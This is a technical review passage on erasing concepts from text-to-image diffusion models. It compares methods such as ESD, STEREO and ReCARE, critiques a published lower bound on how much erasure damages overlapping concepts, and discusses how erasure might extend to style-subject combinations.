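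Kim and colleagues tested a simplified version of SAEParate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, using only single subjects. It removed 71.7% of the targets and kept 60.3% of the other subjects, while SAeUron removed 43.3% and kept 70.8%. The classifier was trained on UnlearnCanvas images, which may look different from this model's output, so the comparison between the methods is more reliable than the percentages. On this model, SAEParate no longer had its clear lead in keeping harmless images.

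In *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (October 2026), Xiao, Deng and colleagues take on a harder task, removing one subject in six styles at once. They average the network's internal features for the subject in the permitted styles, then train the features for the unwanted styles to point away from that average. They also train the model in the ordinary way on all the permitted images, to preserve the rest of what it can draw. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, this removed the subject from 87.1% of the images in unwanted styles. The model still drew the subject correctly in 89.4% of the images in other styles, and drew other subjects correctly 85.6% of the time.

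Success here means only that the classifier no longer recognizes the subject. For "dog in sketch style", any sketch without a dog would count, including a sketch of a cat. Two of the rival methods also have identical scores on four measures, to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison needs some caution.

Xiao and colleagues also tried simply continuing to train the model on the permitted images. This removed the subject from only 30.2% of images in unwanted styles, and the model drew the subject correctly in only 53.3% of images in permitted styles. Leaving a combination out of further training is therefore a poor way to make a model forget it.

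Their experiments also cover Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, both older than Stable Diffusion 3.5. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues include COGFD in their main comparisons, so it is unclear which of the three methods is best, even on the old model on which all three were tested.

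## How overlap between concepts limits erasure

After ESD removed a style-subject pair, the model could hardly draw the style or the subject in other combinations, while COGFD and SAEParate preserved most of its ability to draw both. Much of the damage therefore depends on the method. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) that some of it is unavoidable, because a model's representations of related concepts overlap and removing one concept disturbs the others. They prove a lower bound on this disturbance and compare thirteen erasure methods. They erase single objects, such as horses and castles, so applying the result to combinations requires a further inference.

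### Regions inside the network

Wang and colleagues summarize the network's response to a prompt $p$ in one vector, $\Phi_\theta(p)$. They take the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net, halfway through generation, and average it over all positions in the image. The activation region $R_c$ of a concept $c$ is the set of vectors from all prompts whose images show $c$. The prompt doesn't have to name the concept, so the vector for "a jockey at the racetrack" is in the horse region if the image shows a horse.

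To give these sets a volume, they add a margin of radius $\rho$ around each one, written $R_c^{(\rho)}$. The entanglement coefficient of a target $u$ is the share of its region that other concepts also cover:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\big)}$$

If $\kappa = 0$, the target shares nothing with other concepts, and if $\kappa = 1$, they cover it completely.

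Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ using the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the noun. They pick the target's closest neighbours from ten candidates, then count how many of the target's vectors lie near a neighbour's vector. Two vectors count as near if they are no further apart than two typical vectors of the target. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, this gives a $\kappa$ of 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

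Two more quantities describe the model after erasure, with weights $\hat\theta$:

- Erasure is $\varepsilon$-robust if no prompt whatsoever has more than a probability $\varepsilon$ of producing the target.
- The preservation error $\gamma$ limits how far erasure moves the vectors of prompts for other concepts, on average: $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Phi_{\hat\theta}(p) - \Phi_\theta(p)\rVert < \gamma$. Every other concept has equal weight in this average.

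### The bound and its proof

The main assumption is that images change smoothly with the vectors. If two vectors are a distance $d$ apart, the probability of seeing a given concept differs by at most $Ld$, where $L$ is a constant. This has to hold between the original and the edited model too. A second assumption is that erasure moves every vector in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta > 0$. The proof then has three steps:

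1. Before erasure, a prompt in the target's region produces the target, which the proof treats as a probability of 1. Afterwards the probability is at most $\varepsilon$. By the smoothness assumption, the prompt's vector must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
2. A share $\kappa$ of the target's region also belongs to other concepts. If at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts land there, the average movement over all those prompts is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
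3. The preservation error can't be smaller than this average, so

$$\gamma \geq \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

If $\kappa$ is above zero, no method can achieve both $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$.

To estimate $L$, Wang and colleagues changed the wording of prompts and compared how far the vectors moved with how much the images changed. No pair of prompts gave a value above 0.174. With $L = 0.174$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the target's own vectors must move by at least $0.95/0.174 \approx 5.5$. The bound on $\gamma$ is $0.81 \times 5.5 \approx 4.4$ for horses and $0.27 \times 5.5 \approx 1.5$ for castles. For comparison, when the fine-tuning method TRUST erased horses, it moved the vectors for horse prompts by 15.8 on average, those for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and those for castles and cars by 3.1.

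The smoothness assumption restricts which methods the theorem covers. A program that checks finished pictures and blocks any that show a horse would erase horses without moving any vector, and an edit that acts only after the measured layer might do the same. The proof also needs $L$ to hold between the two models, but Wang and colleagues estimated it only within the original model.

The bound also concerns how far a prompt's vector moves inside the network, rather than whether the model can still draw the concept. Under the smoothness assumption, a small movement can't change an image much, but a large movement may not change it much either. A donkey prompt's vector can move a long way while the picture still shows a donkey.

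### From a shared volume to an average over prompts

The second step of the proof is the weakest. The coefficient $\kappa$ is a share of the target's volume, but $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for all other concepts. Wang and colleagues connect the two by assuming what they call mass-volume regularity, which they say holds when each concept's prompts spread roughly evenly over its region.

An even spread isn't enough. Suppose 100 other concepts have regions as large as the target's. One covers half of the target's region and the other 99 don't overlap it, so $\kappa = 0.5$. With an even spread, half of the first concept's prompts land in the shared area and none of the other concepts' prompts do. So 0.5% of all non-target prompts land there, a hundredth of what the proof needs.

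What does follow, if we accept the minimum movement throughout the target's region and its margin, is

$$\gamma \geq \frac{\lambda(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of prompts for other concepts that land in the target's region. We can replace $\lambda$ with $\kappa$ if the average includes only close neighbours and each of them has at least a share $\kappa$ of its prompts in that region.

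The published figures allow a rough estimate of $\lambda$. Mares cover 78% of the horse region, ponies 72%, stallions 66%, donkeys 41%, foals 38%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. If all the regions are the same size, the average of these figures, 50%, is also the share of the neighbours' prompts that fall in the horse region. Each of the castle's six neighbours covers only 5% to 12% of the castle region. The table assumes that regions are the same size and don't overlap with concepts outside the neighbourhood. Its last row averages over the 64 other concepts in the label list that Wang and colleagues use to classify images.

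| Lower bound on $\gamma$ at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Horse | Castle |
|---|---|---|
| As published, using $\kappa$ | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Using $\lambda$, neighbours only | 2.7 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Using $\lambda$, all 64 other concepts | 0.3 | below 0.1 |

The impossibility result still holds after this correction, as long as some prompts for other concepts fall in the target's region. Horses are also still harder to erase than castles. But the unavoidable disturbance is much smaller than the published formula implies, and it mostly affects a few concepts close to the target.

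The margin weakens the bound a little more. A prompt that lies a distance $\rho$ outside the target's original region may already produce the target less reliably, so erasure doesn't have to move its vector as far. For such a prompt, the smoothness assumption guarantees only that the vector moves at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L - \rho$.

### Thirteen methods

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on five targets in Stable Diffusion v1.4: dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. They used direct prompts, which name the target, and indirect prompts, which describe only things that usually go with it, such as a jockey and a saddle for horses. They also prompted for the target's neighbours and for unrelated objects such as a cactus. CLIP then chose the best label for each picture from a list of 65.

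In the table, "target removed" is the share of images generated from direct prompts that CLIP didn't label as the target. "Neighbours kept" compares accuracy on neighbouring concepts with the original model's.

| Method | What it changes | Target removed | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | weights, by fine-tuning | 99.8% | 18.0% |
| CPE | weights, by fine-tuning | 99.6% | 71.9% |
| SLD | generation only | 99.6% | 58.8% |
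| RECE | weights, by a formula | 99.4% | 56.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | weights, by fine-tuning | 98.5% | 71.5% |
| TRUST | weights, by fine-tuning | 94.2% | 76.4% |
| SalUn | weights, by fine-tuning | 93.7% | 58.4% |
| SAFREE | generation only | 91.4% | 64.7% |
| SEOT | generation only | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| ESD | weights, by fine-tuning | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| UCE | weights, by a formula | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| EDiff | weights, by fine-tuning | 79.4% | 73.4% |
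| SAeUron (without castles) | generation only | 78.4% | 59.0% |

No method both removed more than 90% of the targets and kept more than 80% of the neighbours. STEREO and SEOT are near the two extremes of this trade-off. STEREO searches for inputs that still produce the target, then suppresses everything in the directions it finds. SEOT adjusts the encoding of the prompt without changing the model's weights. It kept 85.1% of the neighbours, but the target still appeared in 24.5% of the images for indirect prompts, compared with 58.7% for the original model, so SEOT removed somewhat more than half of these appearances.

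Overlap can't explain most of STEREO's damage, because other methods kept far more neighbouring concepts at nearly the same level of erasure. CPE's removal rate was 0.2 percentage points lower than STEREO's, but it kept four times as many neighbours. SLD kept three times as many and leaked less on indirect prompts, at 0.5% compared with STEREO's 3.5%. The comparison may undervalue STEREO, which is designed to withstand deliberate attempts to bring a concept back, because these prompts don't test that. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) both report that people can often recover erased concepts.

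The indirect prompts also don't measure $\varepsilon$ as the theorem defines it, because the theorem's $\varepsilon$ is a limit for the worst possible prompt, while the test gives an average over 100 to 235 prompts per target.

### Castles and dogs

The theorem predicts more damage where the overlap is larger. STEREO fits this prediction perfectly on the five main targets, but ESD doesn't:

| Target | Estimated $\kappa$ | Some of its neighbours | Kept by STEREO | Kept by ESD |
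|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, cathedral | 32.0% | 83.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, tiger | 27.6% | 87.4% |
| Horse | 0.81 | mare, donkey, zebra | 14.7% | 81.1% |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, koala | 13.8% | 58.0% |
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, beagle | 1.8% | 93.5% |

ESD kept almost all of the concepts neighbouring dogs, even though dogs have the highest $\kappa$. But it removed only 75% of the dogs, so this isn't a comparison at equal erasure strength.

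The choice of neighbours is a bigger problem. The five neighbours of "dog" (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are all dogs. A model that can no longer draw dogs can't draw labradors either, so STEREO's 1.8% is largely what a user removing dogs would expect. ESD's 93.5% means that the model still drew dogs when someone named the breed. But a model that can't draw castles should still be able to draw a cathedral, which isn't a kind of castle. Part of the fall from 32.0% to 1.8% may therefore reflect how many of the neighbours are kinds of the target.

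The theorem has a similar difficulty. Under the smoothness assumption, a prompt with the same vector as a horse prompt must be equally likely to produce a horse. Many of the prompts that must change under the theorem therefore produce the target, and erasure is supposed to change them. Donkeys and zebras are better examples of unwanted damage, and Wang and colleagues show that erasing horses with STEREO visibly degraded both.

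Five more targets fill the gap between castles and cats: snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars. Nearly all their neighbours are kinds of the target, such as cod and salmon for fish, so the mix of neighbours varies less. Averaged over four methods, the share kept still fell as $\kappa$ rose, from 65.0% for snakes ($\kappa = 0.37$) to 58.8% for cars ($\kappa = 0.83$). The trend is in the predicted direction but much weaker than the one from castle to dog under STEREO.

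Three of the reported individual results passed both 90% removal and 80% preservation: SEOT and AdvUnlearn on castles, and ESD on snakes. Castles and snakes are the two targets with the lowest $\kappa$. ESD on fish ($\kappa = 0.52$) missed by less than a percentage point, so the exact cut-off is not very meaningful.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far the neighbours' vectors moved, which is closer to what the theorem describes. With STEREO, the castle's neighbours moved by 76 and those of the four animals by between 233 and 257, almost exactly in proportion to $\kappa$. (These distances are larger than the earlier ones because they come from another layer and aren't averaged over the image.) The four animals have similar values of $\kappa$, so this effectively compares castles with animals. With ESD, the dog's neighbours moved furthest, by 235, yet the model still drew 93.5% of them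 correctly. The castle's neighbours moved by only 128, but the model lost more of them. At least across these targets, then, the distance the vectors move is a poor predictor of how many pictures are lost.

Finally, the estimate for castles depends heavily on the step and layer at which it is measured. It is 0.27 at step 25 but 0.77 at step 10, which is about the same as the estimate for cats. At other layers it ranges from 0.00 to 0.39. The ranking of the targets is fairly stable, so $\kappa$ may help a developer compare targets within one model, but its absolute value isn't a fixed property of a concept.

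### Other models

On SDXL, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD, on three targets. ESD kept 90.9% of the neighbours when erasing cats ($\kappa = 0.65$), 85.0% for castles (0.72) and 77.1% for dogs (0.92). Retention fell as $\kappa$ rose, as predicted, but three targets would fall into this order by chance one time in six. Castles were the isolated concept in Stable Diffusion v1.4, but they overlap strongly with their neighbours in SDXL.

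Wang and colleagues couldn't test how damage relates to overlap in FLUX, because it has no separate cross-attention layers and a substitute measure of $\kappa$ came out near 1 even for airplanes and teapots. They did find the same kind of selective damage. After ESD removed dogs, cats or castles, the model kept only 35.6% to 40.5% of the neighbours but at least 95% of the unrelated objects.

The FLUX results also suggest that a better text encoder wouldn't solve the problem. The same estimate showed no overlap in T5, FLUX's text encoder, for any of the five targets, yet erasure still damaged their neighbours. In CLIP's text encoder as SDXL uses it, nine of ten concepts overlapped completely with their neighbours. The comparison isn't controlled, since the models differ in many other ways, but it fits the idea that concepts can become entangled in the denoising network itself.

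### From single objects to combinations

Every picture of a child drinking wine is also a picture of a child and a picture of wine, so by definition the activation region of the combination lies entirely inside the regions of "child" and "wine". If either counts among the other concepts, $\kappa$ is exactly 1, higher than for any object that Wang and colleagues tested. Under the published bound, combinations would be among the hardest targets to erase.

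This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues didn't test combinations. The corrected bound makes it much less worrying. Most pictures of children contain no wine, so few prompts for children should fall in the combination's region, and $\lambda$ could be tiny even though $\kappa$ is 1. The prompts at risk would be those near that region, such as a child drinking grape juice from a glass.

The experiments with objects also ran in the opposite direction from removing a combination. They removed a broad concept, such as dogs, and checked narrower ones, such as labradors, whereas removing a combination is more like removing labradors and keeping other dogs. The effect may not be the same in both directions. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui and colleagues found that erasing one concept often damaged a second by a different amount than erasing the second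 damaged the first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *SELECT* that narrow concepts are easier to erase. They copied one cross-attention layer at a time from an erased model into the original to see which layers were responsible for the erasure. For "corgi", a few layers accounted for most of the effect. For "dog", the effect was spread across more layers and depended more on the choice of replacement. A combination may behave differently from a breed, however, because both of the concepts in it have to be preserved.

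ESD's results on style-subject pairs fit the inference, but COGFD's suggest that complete overlap in the sense of $\kappa$ doesn't force heavy losses.

A direct test could use the style-subject pairs in UnlearnCanvas:

1. Record the vectors for a pair such as "cat in sketch style", for its parts, and for harmless neighbours such as "cat in watercolour".
2. Measure the overlap both ways, as the share of the pair's vectors near each neighbour and the share of each neighbour's vectors near the pair.
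3. Erase many different pairs, stopping each time at the same level of removal.
4. Check which of the two shares better predicts the losses among the harmless neighbours.

If the corrected bound is the better guide, the second share should predict the losses, and the first should add little to the prediction. The test should count correct images as well as measure vectors, because movement inside the network predicted lost pictures poorly.

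*GRACE* (2026) provides another possible measure. It describes each concept by the directions inside the network that matter most for erasing it. If the matrices $V_m$ and $V_n$ hold these directions for two concepts, with $K_m$ and $K_n$ directions each, their overlap is

$$O_{mn} = \frac{\lVert V_m^\top V_n\rVert_F^2}{\min(K_m, K_n)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix product. The measure is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the larger. GRACE uses it to avoid repeating the same edit when erasing several concepts at once. The measure could also compare "child drinking wine" with "child", but it gives the same value whichever concept comes first, so it couldn't capture the difference between the two shares.

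Erasure can also go wrong when a prompt merely mentions two objects. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and Self, 2026) shows two errors that earlier methods made when removing "car" from "a yellow car and a green tree". ESD left the car in the picture. Another method removed the car but made the tree yellow. A score that checks only whether there is a tree would not detect this second error.

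### Companions that disappear

The closest evidence on erasing combinations may come from attempts to erase nudity. Pictures of naked people are a subset of pictures of people, a harmless concept, just as pictures of a child with wine are a subset of pictures of children. Kim and colleagues found that after some methods erased nudity, the model had trouble drawing people at all.

They call concepts like "person" co-occurring associated retained concepts, or CARE, and propose a score for them. The edited model generates pictures from prompts that contain the harmless concept, and CLIP compares each picture with the word for that concept and the names of 80 unrelated objects. The score is the share of pictures for which CLIP ranks the harmless concept first. For "person", the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 0.97. After nudity was erased, the model scored 0.11 with STEREO, 0.36 with AdvUnlearn,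 0.89 with ESD, and 0.96 with SPM, which adds small blocking modules to the network.

The same thing happened with other targets. When STEREO erased Van Gogh's style, the score for "stars" fell from 0.89 to 0.31. With MACE, another fine-tuning method, it fell to 0.05, although MACE had preserved people almost perfectly when erasing a different target. So the damage depends on both the method and the target, and a method that does little damage with one target may do much more with another.

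The CARE scores agree well with human counts overall (a correlation of 0.905). A notable exception is STEREO's erasure of nudity, where the score was lower than the human count because people were often still present in the pictures but barely recognizable. The ranking of the methods also changed when Kim and colleagues repeated the scoring with SigLIP, a different network for comparing pictures and text, although they report that it stayed consistent. AdvUnlearn went from second worst to best, with 0.80, well above the original model's 0.47. The evidence that companions can disappear is fairly strong, because the human counts show it too, but the exact ranking of the methods is doubtful.

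The paper's method, ReCARE, tries to protect the companions. It collects words that fit pictures of the target, discards those that are irrelevant or too close to the target, such as "naked", and holds the model's predictions for the remaining words steady during fine-tuning. Afterwards, none of the images generated from the ordinary nudity prompts showed nudity, and "person" scored 0.94. With SigLIP, the score for "person" was 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the original model. At least by these measures, it is possible to remove the target while keeping a concept that contains it.

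### Describing the target more precisely

Several papers, including ReCARE, attribute much of the damage from erasure to how the developer describes the target or to the choice of what the model should draw instead, rather than mostly to overlap between concepts.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, argue against using a single keyword to erase a concept. "Man" and "woman" share features such as faces and bodies, so pushing the model away from the word "man" also pushes it away from women. Instead, they put the target into many scenes and pair each one with a harmless version of the same scene. To erase the actor Henry Cavill, for example, they train the model to treat "Henry Cavill waving" like "a man waving". Because both prompts include waving, the training doesn't push the model to remove it. They report that adding this to existing methods improved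 both erasure and the retention of other concepts.

The choice of replacement also affects how much erasure damages other concepts. Bui and colleagues tried seven replacements for each of five targets. Synonyms did the least damage, but they were also the least effective at removing the target. Close relatives of the target did the next least damage. For example, replacing the English springer with another spaniel did less damage than replacing it with an empty prompt. Erasing almost any concept made the model worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes, which it drew correctly only about 60% of the time to begin with. A developer who wants to protect a concept should therefore check how well the original model draws it.

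In *SELECT*, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying only the replacement concept for ten targets. Distant replacements removed the target more thoroughly but did the most damage to other concepts, both close to the target and further away. Replacements that overlapped with the target did little damage but removed it least. The best balance came from what they call sibling exclusive concepts, which belong to the same category as the target but can't be the same thing. They use one sibling as the replacement and tell the erasure method to preserve the others. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also explicitly aims to preserve neighbouring concepts.

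These results are consistent with the bound, which requires only that some disturbance remain, but they show that many methods cause more damage than necessary. Wang and colleagues tested methods with similar aims, and CPE and TRUST did relatively well. Their study didn't include ReCARE or the proposals by Bui, Pham and Zhang and their colleagues, so it is unclear whether any of these would pass 90% removal and 80% preservation on dogs or horses.

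For a combination, the same advice would mean training the model to treat "a child drinking wine at a wedding" like "a child drinking juice at a wedding", without changing its predictions for adults drinking wine. None of these studies has tested this.
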